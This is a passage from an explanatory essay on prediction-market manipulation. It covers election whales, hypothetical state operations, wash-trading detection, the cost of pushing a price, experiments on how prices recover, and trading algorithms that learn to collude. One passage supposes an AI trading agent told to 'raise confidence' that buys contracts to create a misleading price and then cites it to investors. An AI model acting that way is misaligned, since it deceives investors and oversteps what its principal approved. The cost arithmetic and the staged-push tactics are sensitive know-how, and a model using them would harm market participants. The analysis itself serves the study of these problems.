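Rothschild and Sethi looked for explanations other than manipulation. If Trader B believed Romney would win, he should have bought on Betfair, where Romney contracts were 5 to 10 points cheaper for the last few months of the campaign, although an American would have found Betfair hard to use. If he was hedging, he had most likely bet that share prices would fall, since in earlier elections shares had risen with Republican chances. But share prices dipped slightly when Obama did badly in the first debate, so a Romney contract would have been a poor hedge. Rothschild and Sethi concluded that Trader B was probably trying to keep up donations, morale and turnout. His loss was small compared with the $2.6 billion spent on that year's presidential race. They doubt that he succeeded, because anyone could compare Intrade with Betfair, and people were already discussing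 manipulation.

The timing on election night is the most suggestive evidence, but it is ambiguous. A trader who believed Romney would win might also have stopped buying at 9 p.m., because the results were turning against Romney. Trader B's return about an hour later looks more like a gambler's reluctance to quit than manipulation, because the new bids for Romney were at a much lower price and no swing-state voters were left to influence.

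In 2024 a French trader known as Théo made a similar bet on Polymarket. Bloomberg's *Election-Betting Site Polymarket Says Trump Whale Identified as French Trader* (2024) reported that he had spent more than $45 million through four accounts on Donald Trump's victory. According to Smart and colleagues, this temporarily raised Trump's odds, and many observers suspected that he had intended it to. NBC Philadelphia reported that Polymarket said its investigation, which involved outside experts, had found no sign of manipulation or attempted manipulation. But Polymarket's reputation depended on the answer, and account records would not necessarily show a political motive.

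Théo said he had about $30 million at risk, most of his liquid assets. Sherwood News reported that his accounts held about 25% of the contracts on Trump winning the Electoral College and more than 40% of those on Trump winning the popular vote. He could not have sold them without crashing the price, which makes manipulation for a quick trading profit unlikely. Under Wolfers and Zitzewitz's formula, a trader who puts half of her wealth into contracts at 60 cents must think the event has an 80% chance of happening. By that reasoning, Théo was either very sure Trump would win, unusually willing to take risks, or benefiting from the price itself.

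Trump won, and Fortune (2024) put the four accounts' profit at about $40 million across two markets. Sherwood News later cited an estimate of $79 million.

### Why the result does not reveal the motive

Trader B and Théo each bought one side for weeks, supplied a large share of the money and held until settlement. Many people now remember Théo as a shrewd forecaster, while Trader B remains a suspected manipulator, in large part because Théo's candidate won and Trader B's lost.

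Winning or losing one large election bet is weak evidence of a trader's motive. Suppose half the traders who make such bets are believers and half are manipulators. Believers, who try to be right, win 60% of the time. Manipulators, who will back a candidate they think has only a 45% chance, win 45% of the time. The probability that the trader was a believer then rises from 50% to 57% after a win and falls to 42% after a loss.

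How a trader buys can be more informative. Someone who believes in her bet wants to pay as little as possible, so she should use the cheapest exchange and avoid moving the price, while a manipulator wants to move it, preferably while people are watching. The evidence against Trader B is stronger by this standard, because he kept large visible orders in place on the more expensive exchange. But many details fit both motives. Théo's four accounts could have saved him money by hiding the size of his purchases from sellers, but they could equally have made one man's opinion look like that of several people.

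Someone who sees only a percentage on a screen can't tell why traders placed their bets. *Prediction Laundering* (2026), a study of Polymarket, argues that a price leaves out the context of each bet, including whether the trader was hedging or manipulating. Investigators can look for evidence of intent in emails, instructions and outside investments, and the legal rules on manipulation often require them to prove intent with such evidence.

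### A state as the buyer

A foreign government could have a large outside incentive and would hardly notice the cost. The Atlantic Council's *Weaponizing the odds*, a 2026 article from a Washington research institute, describes how a government might manipulate a market. The government picks a thinly traded contract on whether a regime will fall by a given date and moves the price with a single six-figure trade. Networks of social media accounts and friendly media outlets then cite the market as neutral evidence that the regime is in trouble. Journalists and investors may pick up the story, and the operators can add AI-generated video or documents to support it.

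Suppose the contract stands at 8 cents, which is also the true probability, and the government buys 500,000 contracts at an average of 20 cents. It pays $100,000 for contracts worth $40,000, so it expects to lose $60,000 to get the headline. That is cheap for a state if the price stays up long enough for the campaign to spread.

Parts of this scenario have happened separately. Small sums have moved thin markets, and newspapers treated Matt Mahan's inflated price as news. The Atlantic Council also cites the February 2026 indictment of at least two people in Israel accused of using classified intelligence to bet on Polymarket. Because that case concerns people profiting from true information, it is evidence that people with state secrets use these markets, but not that states falsify prices. The rest of the scenario is conjecture. The article names no government that has bought contracts and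 then circulated the price, and there appears to be no publicly confirmed case.

This worry predates today's platforms. In 2003 the US government cancelled the Policy Analysis Market, a planned market on events in the Middle East, partly because critics feared that terrorists would trade in it to distract from their real targets. Rasooly and Rozzi point out that the market would not have offered bets on the place or time of attacks.

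Even outside foreign affairs, confirmed cases of manipulation meant to change beliefs are hard to find, because confirming one requires knowing both who made the trade and why. In the historical cases, usually only one of these is known. Trader B remains unnamed, though his orders are known in detail. Théo's nationality and holdings are known, but whether he had any outside incentive is a guess.

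### Wash trading and the appearance of a crowd

High trading volume makes a false price more persuasive, because readers tend to assume that the price combines the knowledge of many people. Inflated volume can also bring a contract to people's attention, because Polymarket's home page ranks markets by their volume over the past 24 hours by default.

In *Network-Based Detection of Wash Trading* (2026, first released in November 2025), Sirolly, Ma and colleagues at Columbia University estimated how much of Polymarket's volume was fake. They started from the fact that wash traders repeatedly return to a position of zero so that they can reuse their money. Legitimate market makers do this too, but they trade with the general public, whereas wash traders trade mostly with one another.

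The method gives each account a starting score between 0 and 1, the share of its trading that took place in markets where it closed its positions. It then repeatedly replaces each score with the average of the account's starting score and the volume-weighted mean score of its trading partners. Two accounts that trade only with each other and always close their positions start at 1 and stay there. A market maker also starts at 1, but if all her customers hold their contracts until settlement, they start at 0. Her score settles at 2/3 and theirs at 1/3. For each market, the method then picks the cutoff that minimizes trading between accounts above and below it. It flags a trade only if both accounts are above the cutoff.

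It flagged almost 25% of Polymarket's volume from November 2022 to October 2025, and 14% of its 1.26 million accounts. The flagged share of weekly volume peaked at nearly 60% in December 2024, dropped below 5% by May 2025 and was back at about 20% in early October. Over the whole period, it flagged 45% of volume in sports markets, 17% in election markets and 3% in cryptocurrency markets. In one week in March 2025, it flagged 95% of election volume.

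In a market on US job growth, 16 accounts passed about 95 contracts along a chain of 985 trades in less than a day. The trades produced about 93,000 contracts of volume from a stake of less than $100.

These are estimates, since nobody has a list of proven wash trades to check them against. The method can miss wash trades. Under the researchers' preferred settings, it did not flag an account that sold 12,000 contracts to three partners and bought them back 280 times within hours. *The Anatomy of a Decentralized Prediction Market* (2026) found a median share of 0.97% across 600 Polymarket markets, but this is a lower bound because its simpler test cannot detect schemes that can be found only by analyzing many accounts together. *Whether Is Not When* (2026) used the Columbia method on contracts with deadlines and flagged 13.8% of the contracts traded. The true share probably varies widely with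 the period and the type of market.

Most of these traders probably wanted the future Polymarket token rather than influence over the public, and Polymarket charged no fees at the time, so their trades cost them little. But a manipulator could use the same technique. She could spend $5,000 on real purchases to raise the price in a quiet market, then pass contracts among her own accounts until the site showed $2 million in volume. A reporter who checked the volume before quoting the price would be falsely reassured. Counting accounts would not help much either, because some of the clusters Sirolly and colleagues identified contain tens of thousands. The manipulator would lose money mainly when outsiders sometimes stepped into the middle of a planned trade, and the wash-trading clusters usually lost money overall.

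### An agent told to raise confidence

The Atlantic Council article also describes how a film studio could spend part of its marketing budget on contracts that pay if a film earns more than $100 million in its opening weekend, then show reporters the higher price as a sign of strong demand. People at the studio would have decided to create a misleading price, but if a trading agent bought the contracts, it could be harder to tell where that decision was made.

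Suppose a company gives an AI agent a budget, a trading account and the instruction "raise confidence in our product launch". On a prediction market, a contract that pays $1 if the product ships by June 30 costs 45 cents. The agent also forecasts a 45% chance. It buys 30,000 contracts for $18,000, which raises the price to 75 cents, and cites the new price in a message to investors. By the agent's own forecast the contracts are worth $13,500, so its expected loss is $4,500.

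This fits the definition because the agent would not have bought the contracts if investors could not see the price. But the manager who wrote the instruction may never have thought of prediction markets. She may have wanted the agent to publish test results or answer customers' questions, which would raise confidence by giving people better reasons for it.

The goal of raising confidence was hers, but the agent chose to pursue it with a misleading price. A false signal could satisfy the agent's goal, and nobody had told it to avoid one. Her responsibility grows with what she knows. If she reads a log of the trade and still lets the message go out, she has adopted the method as her own. If she never reads the log, the company has manipulated a market although nobody there decided to.

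The same purchase could be honest. If the company's engineers had told the agent that the product was finished, its forecast might be 90%, and buying at 60 cents would move the price towards the truth. The purchase would still raise a different problem, because the company controls the launch date. The exchange would receive identical orders in both cases, so an investigator would need the agent's instructions and its forecast at the time of the trade to tell them apart.

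## What a false price costs and how long it lasts

The company's agent in the last example expected to lose $4,500 on its purchase, assuming it bought only once and nobody traded against it. If other traders push the price back to 45 cents before the investors look, the agent has to buy again. The cost of a false price depends on how far the manipulator wants to move the price and how many times she has to move it.

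### What one push costs

An automated market maker makes the cost easy to calculate. Under the constant-product rule that Rasooly and Rozzi set out, a market maker with Y "yes" contracts and N "no" contracts in stock prices a "yes" at N/(N + Y). When a buyer pays x dollars, the market maker creates x "yes" and x "no" contracts and adds them to its stock. This is safe, since one of each always pays exactly $1 between them. It then hands the buyer q "yes" contracts, just enough to bring the product of the two stocks back to its old value:

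(Y + x − q)(N + x) = YN, which gives q = x(N + x + Y)/(N + x)

Suppose the market maker starts with 1,000 of each, so the price is 50 cents, and suppose the true chance is also 50%. A manipulator who wants a higher price then faces these costs:

| Price she wants | She pays | Contracts she gets | Their true worth | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55 cents | $105.50 | 201 | $100.50 | $5 |
| 60 cents | $225 | 408 | $204 | $21 |
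| 80 cents | $1,000 | 1,500 | $750 | $250 |
| 90 cents | $2,000 | 2,667 | $1,333 | $667 |

Doubling the push from 5 cents to 10 roughly quadruples her expected loss, because she buys twice as many contracts and overpays twice as much for each. The money she needs and the loss she expects both grow in proportion to the market maker's stock of contracts. If the market maker held 100,000 of each contract, she would need about $10,550 for the 5-cent push and would expect to lose about $500.

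Suppose other traders know the true chance is 50%. When a "yes" contract trades at 80 cents, they buy "no" contracts until the "yes" price is back at 50 cents. They spend $500 on 1,500 contracts with an expected value of $750, so they expect to gain the $250 that the manipulator expects to lose. The market maker has the same stock as at the start. If the manipulator still wants the price at 80 cents, she has to spend another $1,000 and expect to lose another $250. If other traders push the price back every hour, keeping it up for a day takes 24 purchases, $24,000 in cash and an expected loss of $6,000. If nobody pushes it back, her expected loss stays at $250 for as long as the contract trades.

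Traders earn much less by correcting small pushes. A trader who brings the price back from 80 cents can expect to earn 50% on the money. Bringing it back from 55 cents takes about $95.50 and earns an expected $5, or about 5%, and few people will spend an hour reading polls for $5. An order book has no pricing formula, but the same logic applies, since whoever sells to the manipulator at too high a price expects to gain what the manipulator loses.

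### The theory that manipulators improve prices

An optimistic theory holds that manipulators make a market more accurate, because other traders are rewarded for correcting false prices. It starts from a model that the economist Albert Kyle published in 1985. In this model, an informed trader knows what an asset is worth, while noise traders buy and sell for reasons unrelated to its worth. A market maker sees only the sum of their orders and sets the price at its best estimate of the asset's worth given that sum.

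Because the market maker can't tell informed buying from noise, it raises the price by a fixed amount for each contract in the total net order. This price impact equals the standard deviation of the contract's worth divided by twice the standard deviation of the noise traders' net order. Suppose the contract's worth averages 50 cents with a standard deviation of 10 cents, and the noise traders' net order has a standard deviation of 1,000 contracts. The price impact is then 10/2,000, or 0.005 cents per contract. A trader who knows that the contract is worth 60 cents does best by buying 1,000. On average, this raises the price to 55 cents, halfway to the contract's true worth, and earns her 5 cents per contract, or $50 in total.

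If the noise doubles to 2,000 contracts, each contract moves the price half as much. The informed trader now buys 2,000 contracts, the price still goes to 55 on average, and she earns $100. The price is as accurate as before, but the information is worth twice as much. If finding out the truth costs $70, somebody will now do it, whereas nobody would have when it earned only $50. That research makes the price more accurate, and the noise traders' losses pay for it.

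Hanson and Oprea (2009), in *A Manipulator Can Aid Prediction Market Accuracy*, added a manipulator to this model. Her loss is proportional to the square of the gap between the market price and her target price. The other traders don't know her target, only its average and how much it might vary. If they expect her to buy 3,000 contracts, they subtract 3,000 from the total before inferring anything from it, so her expected buying doesn't affect the price. Her unexpected buying acts as noise, which can raise accuracy on average by making it more profitable to be informed. In *Rah Price Manipulators*, a blog post, Hanson calls manipulators "in essence noise traders" and predicts that a real-money market will become more accurate when people know that wealthy interests want to manipulate it.

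This conclusion depends on what the other traders know and can afford. *Manipulators Increase Information Market Accuracy* (Hanson and Oprea, 2004), the first version of the paper, assumed that traders are risk-neutral, meaning they care only about expected profit, and that they can get better information by working harder. Real traders run out of money and dislike large risks, and sometimes there is no better information to find. Anyone could compare Matt Mahan's price of 96 cents with the polls, but no poll measures the chance that a foreign government will fall by June.

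Traders also have to be roughly right about how much the manipulator will trade. In the example with more noise, each contract moved the price by 0.0025 cents. If everyone expects her to buy 1,000 contracts and she buys 5,000, the extra 4,000 raise the price by 10 cents. The theory also concerns only average accuracy. A market can be more accurate over a year because manipulators attract skilled traders, and still show a false price for an hour on the day that matters.

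### What happened in laboratory markets

Hanson, Oprea and the economist David Porter tested the idea in *Information Aggregation and Manipulation in an Experimental Market* (2006). Each participant had a partial clue about what an asset would pay, and they traded the asset with one another. In some sessions, the experimenters paid some traders extra for a higher price. These traders made higher bids, but the price was no less accurate. The other traders expected inflated bids and changed the prices at which they would trade, which cancelled the effect.

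People can draw the wrong conclusion from an accurate price. To test this, Oprea, Porter and colleagues added observers in *Can Manipulators Mislead Prediction Market Observers?* who received no clues and had to forecast the asset's value from market prices alone. The prices improved the observers' forecasts, even though the prices reflected only part of what the traders knew. The experimenters then gave some traders a stake in the observers' forecasts. Those traders tried to manipulate the price, but the forecasts did not become less accurate.

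Porter also wrote the main experimental paper on the other side, *Affecting Policy by Manipulating Prediction Markets* (2013), with Cary Deck and Shengle Lin. They reported that manipulators could destroy the information in the prices and mislead the people who forecast from them.

In the 2006 experiment, manipulators also earned money from trading, so every overpriced purchase reduced their pay. The manipulators in 2013 had plenty of money and only wanted to mislead the forecasters, so trading losses did not hold them back. A government that spends $60,000 on a headline is more like the manipulators of 2013, while a campaign volunteer betting her own savings is more like those of 2006.

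Both results come from closed markets, where outsiders who heard about a mispriced asset could not bring in new money. On Polymarket they can, so the 2013 result may exaggerate what a rich manipulator can do in a market that many people watch. Rasooly and Rozzi also point out that the traders in such experiments are usually students, that the topics are abstract, such as the number of balls in an urn, and that each experiment can run only a few markets.

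### Random bets in real markets

*Can Asset Markets Be Manipulated?* (1998) describes Colin Camerer's attempt to manipulate racetrack betting, the first well-known attempt of its kind outside the laboratory. He placed bets of $500 and $1,000 on randomly chosen horses, then cancelled them about 12 minutes later. The tracks used pari-mutuel betting, in which all stakes go into a pool that the winners share, so a large bet on a horse visibly shortens its odds. Rasooly and Rozzi report that the bets' effect on the odds appears to have vanished within around 20 minutes.

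Camerer's experiment is weaker evidence of self-correction than it seems, because he withdrew his bets. It tested whether other bettors would follow a false signal and keep the odds distorted after he had left, so it was closer to a test of spoofing than of a purchase that the buyer holds. Horse races are also repeated, so bettors may largely agree on what each horse's odds should be.

In a 2000 experiment, Rhode and Strumpf placed 15 bets in two related presidential markets on the Iowa Electronic Markets, a small prediction-market exchange run by the University of Iowa. Prices moved at first, but other traders quickly reversed the changes. With so few bets, though, a small lasting effect would have been indistinguishable from ordinary price changes during the campaign.

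Rasooly and Rozzi solved that problem by manipulating hundreds of markets at once on Manifold, a site with about 10,000 active users. Most markets there run on an automated market maker and a platform currency called mana. Users could buy 100 mana for a dollar but could not exchange it for cash. They could give their winnings to charity at the same rate, and they competed on a leaderboard. Prices were still well calibrated, with events priced at about 40% happening about 40% of the time.

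Between December 2023 and April 2024, Rasooly and Rozzi randomly assigned 817 markets to three groups. They bought "yes" in the first group until the price had risen by 5 percentage points, bought "no" in the second until it had fallen by 5, and left the third alone. They then recorded prices every hour for 30 days and once more after 60 days. Since the markets were assigned at random, any lasting difference between the groups must come from the bets.

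The gap between the "yes" and "no" groups started at 10 points. It fell to 7.5 points after a week, 6.9 after 30 days and 5.6 after 60 days, so more than half of the distortion was still there after two months. Some markets had settled by then, and a settled contract goes to 0 or 100% regardless of any earlier distortion in its price. In the 771 markets that were still open, the gap was 5.9 points. All of these gaps were far too large to be due to chance.

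Upward pushes may have lasted slightly better than downward ones. After a week, the "yes" group was about 4.4 points above the untouched markets and the "no" group 3.1 points below them, but the difference between the two effects could be due to chance.

Each bet cost at most 200 mana, or $2. Rasooly and Rozzi excluded markets that were more expensive to move and those with fewer than 10 traders. The remaining markets were quiet, with an average of 27 traders and less than 25 cents' worth of trading in the day before the bet. Many prices probably stayed wrong because hardly anyone was watching. However, bots that try to exploit mispriced markets were monitoring some of them. These bots did a large share of the trading on Manifold, but they did not remove the effect.

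Busier markets recovered faster. This table gives the share of the push that had disappeared after a week:

| Type of market | Markets of this type | All other markets |
|---|---|---|
| Some trading in the previous 24 hours | 51% | 19% |
| Same question on the forecasting site Metaculus | 47% | 23% |
| More traders than the median | 33% | 17% |
| More comments than the median | 31% | 16% |
| Higher total volume than the median | 31% | 19% |

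Only the first difference is statistically significant, and the last could easily be chance. The types also overlap, since markets with many traders tend to have many comments. But the pattern makes sense, because Metaculus publishes forecasts that do not come from trading, and a trader who could see one had less reason to rely on Manifold's price. Even in the quarter of markets with the most traders, which averaged 56 traders each, 63% of the push remained after a week.

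### Why the price came only part of the way back

Rasooly and Rozzi's model helps explain why the price does not fully return. After a push from 50 to 55 cents, every trader's best response pushes the price down. A trader who puts the chance at 70% holds fewer "yes" contracts because they now cost more, one who puts it at 52% switches to "no", and one who puts it at 30% buys more "no". But each trader is cautious and has limited money, and each purchase makes the next one less attractive. In a simulation with 11 traders, who had 100 units of money each and beliefs spread evenly from 0 to 100%, the price went only about 40% of the way back before settling.

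The manipulated price came back further and faster when there were more traders. The same happened when traders agreed with each other, since traders who all believe in 50% will all bet against 55%. Traders who learned from the price helped the manipulator, because treating the market as evidence moved their own beliefs towards 55% and gave them less reason to bet against it. When traders adopted the market's number as their own belief, the price did not come back at all.

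In late 2024 Manifold introduced markets in a second currency, Sweepcash, which users could exchange for dollars at nearly one to one. Rasooly and Rozzi repeated the experiment in 110 of these markets, using 4-point pushes and no control group. The average bet cost $15.72 and the largest $175. The gap between the two groups shrank from 8 points over the following week, but prices in the "yes" group stayed higher on every day they measured. Among markets with recent trading, about 43% of the push disappeared, compared with 51% in the mana markets. Cash made little obvious difference, though 110 markets are too few for a precise comparison. Manifold closed the Sweepcash markets in February 2025, so data collection ended after six days for part of the sample.

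These experiments show that small, plausible distortions can last for weeks in small markets, but they are a poor guide to large distortions. Mitt Romney's price on Intrade jumped 8 cents in 2012 and quickly fell back, and the 44-cent collapse of George W. Bush's price in 2004 was over within minutes. A sudden large move attracts attention and offers a better return to anyone who trades against it. Rasooly and Rozzi expect that large pushes may also fail because other traders don't find them credible.

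That suggests giving a price several small pushes instead of one large one. Suppose a manipulator adds 5 points at the start of each week, and a quarter of the total distortion disappears before the next push. The price is 8.75 points too high after the second push and 18 points too high after the eighth. Nobody has tested this. The calculation assumes that traders correct the same share of a large gap as of a small one, which is doubtful. But Rasooly and Rozzi also think that repeated bets would work better than the single ones they made.

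A false price could last longer in a market with a lot of money in it than in a small one. Pushing the price 4 points there is expensive, so pushing it back is too, and other traders may conclude that anyone who spends so much must know something. Kalshi's report that the million-dollar bet on Spencer Pratt affected the price for nine seconds is evidence against this, but it is one case and comes from the exchange itself.

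### How much of the money a whale needs

Smart and colleagues studied the same question in terms of the whale's share of the market's capital. They simulated 100 traders who repeatedly received noisy information about an election and bet according to their beliefs, budgets and tolerance for risk. They added one whale who always valued the contract above its true worth.

Their mathematical version uses the same demand formula as Wolfers and Zitzewitz. Call the whale's share of all the money ρ, her valuation W, the true chance η and the price m. Buying and selling balance when

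(1 − ρ)(η − m) + ρ(W − m) = 0, which gives m − η = ρ(W − η)

The error in the price equals the whale's share of the money times the error in her valuation. If the true chance is 50% and a whale with 30% of the money values the contract at 60 cents, the price ends up at 53 cents.

In the simulations, the whale needed about 40% of all the money to cause a meaningful error. That figure depends on how much she overvalued the contract. Smart and colleagues set her valuation only 10 cents too high, so the formula gives an error of 4 cents at a 40% share. If a manipulator buys as though the event were certain, she overvalues the contract by 50 cents, and 8% of the money produces the same 4-cent error. The simulated prices were also noisy before the whale arrived, with typical errors of 7 to 30 cents depending on the settings, which makes a small distortion hard to see.

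The cost of holding a false price depends on how much money other traders would commit if they saw it, and that amount can change quickly. Suppose a candidate in a small race has a 40% chance of winning, and the people following the race believe this and would together commit $3,000. A trader who spends $1,000 as though victory were certain has a quarter of the money and can hold the price at 55 cents. If newcomers who also believe the chance is 40% bring another $3,000, her share falls to a seventh and the price to just under 49 cents.

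How long a distortion lasts depends on how the other traders form their beliefs. In the model, each trader combines new information with her previous belief. Stubborn traders give the previous belief more weight, so a market of them is slow to recover from a shock that has misled them. After three rounds, less than 3% of an error in a trader's belief remains if the previous belief has a weight of 0.3, but about 73% remains if the weight is 0.9.

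Smart and colleagues then let traders also follow the market price. With a whale holding 30% of the money, weak or moderate herding barely slowed the price's recovery. When traders followed the price entirely, it recovered more slowly and swung back and forth. This agrees with Rasooly and Rozzi's finding that the effect of a push never fades if traders adopt the market price as their own estimate, but it also suggests that prices can still recover when traders do a fair amount of copying.

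Well-informed traders earned more when the whale was present, as Hanson and Oprea's theory predicts. But in the model, every trader gets a fresh signal of the truth each round, and the whale has nothing to gain outside the market that would lead her to add money as she loses. Both assumptions make the false price easier to correct than it might be in a neglected market with a determined buyer.

### Who does the correcting

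All of these models depend on somebody who notices that a price is wrong and has money to bet against it. Few people on Polymarket seem to do this well, according to *Prediction Market Accuracy: Crowd Wisdom or Informed Minority?*, a 2026 working paper by Roberto Gomez-Cram, Yunhan Guo, Theis Ingerslev Jensen and Howard Kung of London Business School and Yale. Stephanie reports in *Polymarket's "smart money" is just 3% of users, study finds* that they examined every transaction from 2023 to 2025, covering 1.72 million accounts, 210,322 markets and about $13.76 billion in trading.

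Only 3.14% of the accounts qualified as skilled winners. Their trades predict both later prices and final outcomes, as Gomez-Cram explains in *How are prediction markets like Polymarket more accurate than Wall Street analysts?*, and they react to news immediately. Most trading volume comes from the majority, whose trades "do not systematically improve price accuracy", according to the paper as quoted in Futurism's *Crowd Control*. The majority's losses pay the skilled minority, much as noise traders pay the informed trader in Kyle's model. The pattern may have continued in 2026. CBS News' *Most Polymarket users lost money betting on the U.S. midterms, report finds* cites an analysis in which more than half of the accounts that bet on the midterms lost money.

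The skilled group may be smaller than 3.14% of accounts. *Wisdom of a Few?* (LeCompte, 2026) reports that only 44% of the skilled accounts still qualified when tested on trades outside the original sample. Some of the rest had probably been lucky. Even the full 3.14% amounts to about 54,000 accounts, or one for every four markets. Each skilled trader can cover many markets, but they have good reason to concentrate on those where they can bet large sums.

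Profits are also a poor guide to who is correcting prices. Skilled traders and market makers together took a little over 30% of the gains, so most went to accounts the study classed as neither. *Whether Is Not When* cites a separate finding that the top 1% of profitable users took 76.5% of all profits. A trader who made one enormous bet and happened to be right would be among them, even if her bet had not made the price more accurate.

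Trading in Kalshi's 2024 election markets was similarly concentrated. *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (Crane and Strumpf, 2026) used trading records from Kalshi. Traders with more than 100 trades accounted for 93% of the volume, and the candidates they backed were unrelated to the politics of where they lived. People who traded only once looked much more like supporters, and put 73% of their money on Kamala Harris. Because the active traders set the prices, the supporters did not bias them, and Kalshi's presidential prices were more accurate than the leading poll-based models.

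The exception was the House of Representatives. Six days before the election, Kalshi opened contracts on 24 districts, which drew less than $250,000 in total. Crane and Strumpf measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared gap between forecast and outcome, where lower is better. Kalshi scored 0.241 on these races and the polling site FiveThirtyEight scored 0.192. A forecast of 50% for every race would have scored 0.25. Anyone who believed FiveThirtyEight could have made money by betting against Kalshi's prices, but too few people did so to correct them. Nobody has suggested that these prices were manipulated, but too few people would have bet against a manipulated price to correct it either.

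Skilled traders may also choose to leave a suspicious price alone. Suppose a large order raises a contract from 40 cents to 55. If the buyer is a manipulator, the true chance is still 40%, and betting against her earns an expected 15 cents per contract. If the buyer knows something that makes the true chance 90%, the same bet loses an expected 35 cents. The bet is therefore worth making only if the probability that the buyer is informed is below 30%. Polymarket has had enough suspected insider trading for traders to worry about this, which helps a manipulator because her orders look the same as an insider's.

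False prices should last longest early in a race, because traders who bet against them must wait longer to be paid. If a manipulator raises a contract on the 2028 election from an accurate 50 cents to 55, another trader can buy "no" at 45 cents and get back 50 on average. That is an 11% return over two years, or about 5.4% a year, on a bet that loses everything half the time. A trader with skill and limited capital can find better uses for the money. The same 5-cent error is much more attractive a week before the election, when the 11% return takes only a week.

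A neglected market is cheap to distort, but few people see its price, and the first news story about it may attract traders who correct the price, as seems to have happened with Mahan. *Whether Is Not When* cites a finding by Ibrahim and Zaki that news outlets cite a market more often in the days after a large price move. The manipulator may therefore get her headline from a jump that other traders have already reversed by the time people read about it.

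## Trading algorithms that learn to manipulate

Rasooly and Rozzi decided in advance which prices to push and how far, whereas programs that use reinforcement learning have to find a strategy themselves. Economists and computer scientists have put such programs into simulated markets to see whether they distort prices without being instructed to. Several did, but nearly all of them did so to make trading profits rather than to influence what people believe.

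### How Q-learning works

Much of this research uses Q-learning. The program keeps a table with a row for each situation it can face, called a state, and a column for each action it can take. Each entry estimates the total profit, now and later, from taking that action in that state.

Take a made-up program with two states and two actions. Last round's price was either near its expected level or far from it, and the program can trade gently or hard. Each round, it finds the row for the current state, takes the action with the highest entry, and sees what it earned and which state comes next. It then revises the entry it has just used:

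new entry = (1 − α) × old entry + α × (profit + d × highest entry in the next state)

The number α, between 0 and 1, sets how much weight the program gives a new experience relative to all earlier ones. The number d, also between 0 and 1, sets how much the program values profit in later rounds.

Suppose α is 0.1 and d is 0.95. In the "near" row, the entries are 100 for trading hard and 98 for trading gently. The highest entry in the "far" row is 60. The program trades hard and earns $8, but this moves the price far from its expected level. The new entry for trading hard is 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × (8 + 0.95 × 60), or 96.5. That is below 98, so the next time the price is near its expected level, the program will trade gently, even though trading hard made money. If trading gently earns $6 and keeps the price near its expected level, its entry rises from 98 to 98.11.

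The program sometimes picks an action at random, less often as training goes on. If it always took the action with the highest entry, it would never correct an entry that was too low for another action. In one common scheme, the probability of a random choice is e^(−βt), where t is the number of earlier visits to a situation. If β is 0.0000005, the program still chooses at random 61% of the time after a million visits, but less than 1% of the time after ten million.

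Goldstein's 2026 paper for a European Central Bank conference, *AI Trading in Financial Markets*, calls this basic version reactive. It takes later profit into account through the last term of the formula, but it learns what follows a trade only by making that trade repeatedly. A planning version, also called coupled Q-learning, has extra structure for anticipating how today's trade will change tomorrow's state. If other traders tend to buy after a price rise, a planning program can accept a loss on a purchase today to set up a profitable sale tomorrow.

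### Two speculators who learn to hold back

Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, studied reactive programs in an extended version of Kyle's model. Each round, a new asset trades and expires at a randomly drawn value, like a contract that settles the same day. Two speculators know the value in advance. Noise traders buy and sell at random. A third group ignores news, buying when the price is below its long-run average and selling when it is above. These could be small investors who trade on price charts, or pension funds that hold contracts as insurance. A market maker sees the combined orders of the speculators and noise traders and sets a price, weighing the cost of holding inventory against the error in the price.

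Dou and colleagues let Q-learning programs play the two speculators and compared their profits with two benchmarks. In the competitive benchmark, each speculator does the best she can for herself in that round. In the cartel benchmark, the two act as one trader. Suppose the asset is worth 60 cents, its long-run average is 50, and each contract bought raises the price by 0.005 cents, as in the earlier example of Kyle's model. The outcomes are then as follows:

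| What the two speculators do | Contracts each buys | Price | Profit for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compete | 667 | 56.7 cents | $22.22 |
| Act as a cartel | 500 | 55 cents | $25 |
| One cheats on the cartel | 750 and 500 | 56.25 cents | $28.13 and $18.75 |

Holding back is profitable if both programs do it, but each could earn more by cheating. Members of human cartels usually deal with this by talking to each other. The programs could not communicate, and each optimized only its own profit.

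Their profits still ended up close to the cartel level. Dou and colleagues measured this with an index that is 0 at the competitive profit and 1 at the cartel profit. With little noise trading, the index averaged about 0.75 across 1,000 simulations, so profits were about 10% above the competitive level. In the example, each speculator would earn about $24.30.

To find out what deterred cheating, the researchers waited until the programs' strategies had settled and then forced one program to trade more aggressively for a single round. It earned more in that round, and the other program lost money. In the next round both traded aggressively, and both did worse than usual. The researchers also disturbed the price through the noise traders' orders. A disturbance equal to 0.25% of a speculator's usual order had no effect on the programs, but disturbances of 2.5%, 11.5% and 15% set off about the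 same burst of aggressive trading, which mostly ended after two rounds.

This all-or-nothing response is typical of a price-trigger strategy, in which traders hold back as long as the price stays within a certain range and compete hard for a while when it leaves that range. The price takes the place of communication, because an unusual price is a sign that somebody may have cheated. When the researchers removed last round's price from the programs' tables, the extra profit disappeared.

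A program can learn this without any information that it has a rival. While both programs choose mostly at random, trading hard looks best in every state. As the random choices fade, both trade hard, the price stays far from its expected level and profits are poor, so the entries in the "far" row end up low. Then, each time a program trades hard in the "near" state, the formula lowers the entry for that choice because it leads to the "far" row, as in the drop from 100 to 96.5. Eventually trading gently has the higher entry, and both programs switch to it.

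When noise trading was heavy, the programs also earned more than competitors would, but for a different reason. Suppose trading hard earns $9 on average and trading gently earns $8, but random orders can add or subtract $50 when the program trades hard. One bad loss can lower the program's estimate for trading hard so much that it stops choosing that strategy, and the estimate is never corrected. After a lucky gain, the program keeps trading hard, so later results correct the estimate. Bad luck thus permanently eliminates aggressive strategies, even if they are better. Dou and colleagues call this over-pruning and nickname it "artificial stupidity", in contrast to the price-trigger route, which they nickname "artificial intelligence".

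The two kinds of collusion responded differently to changes in the simulation. With heavy noise, when one program was forced to cheat, the other did not react, and how much the programs valued future profit hardly mattered. A higher α raised the extra profit because one bad experience then counted for more. With little noise, programs that valued future profit more colluded more. Price-trigger collusion also needed many investors who ignore news. Without them, the price mostly reflected noise, and the programs could learn too little about each other from it.

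In the paper's results, average profits stayed above the competitive level at all noise levels, though the extra profit was lowest at middling noise. Goldstein summarizes the research as showing collusion at low and high noise "but not in the middle", which is more clear-cut than the results.

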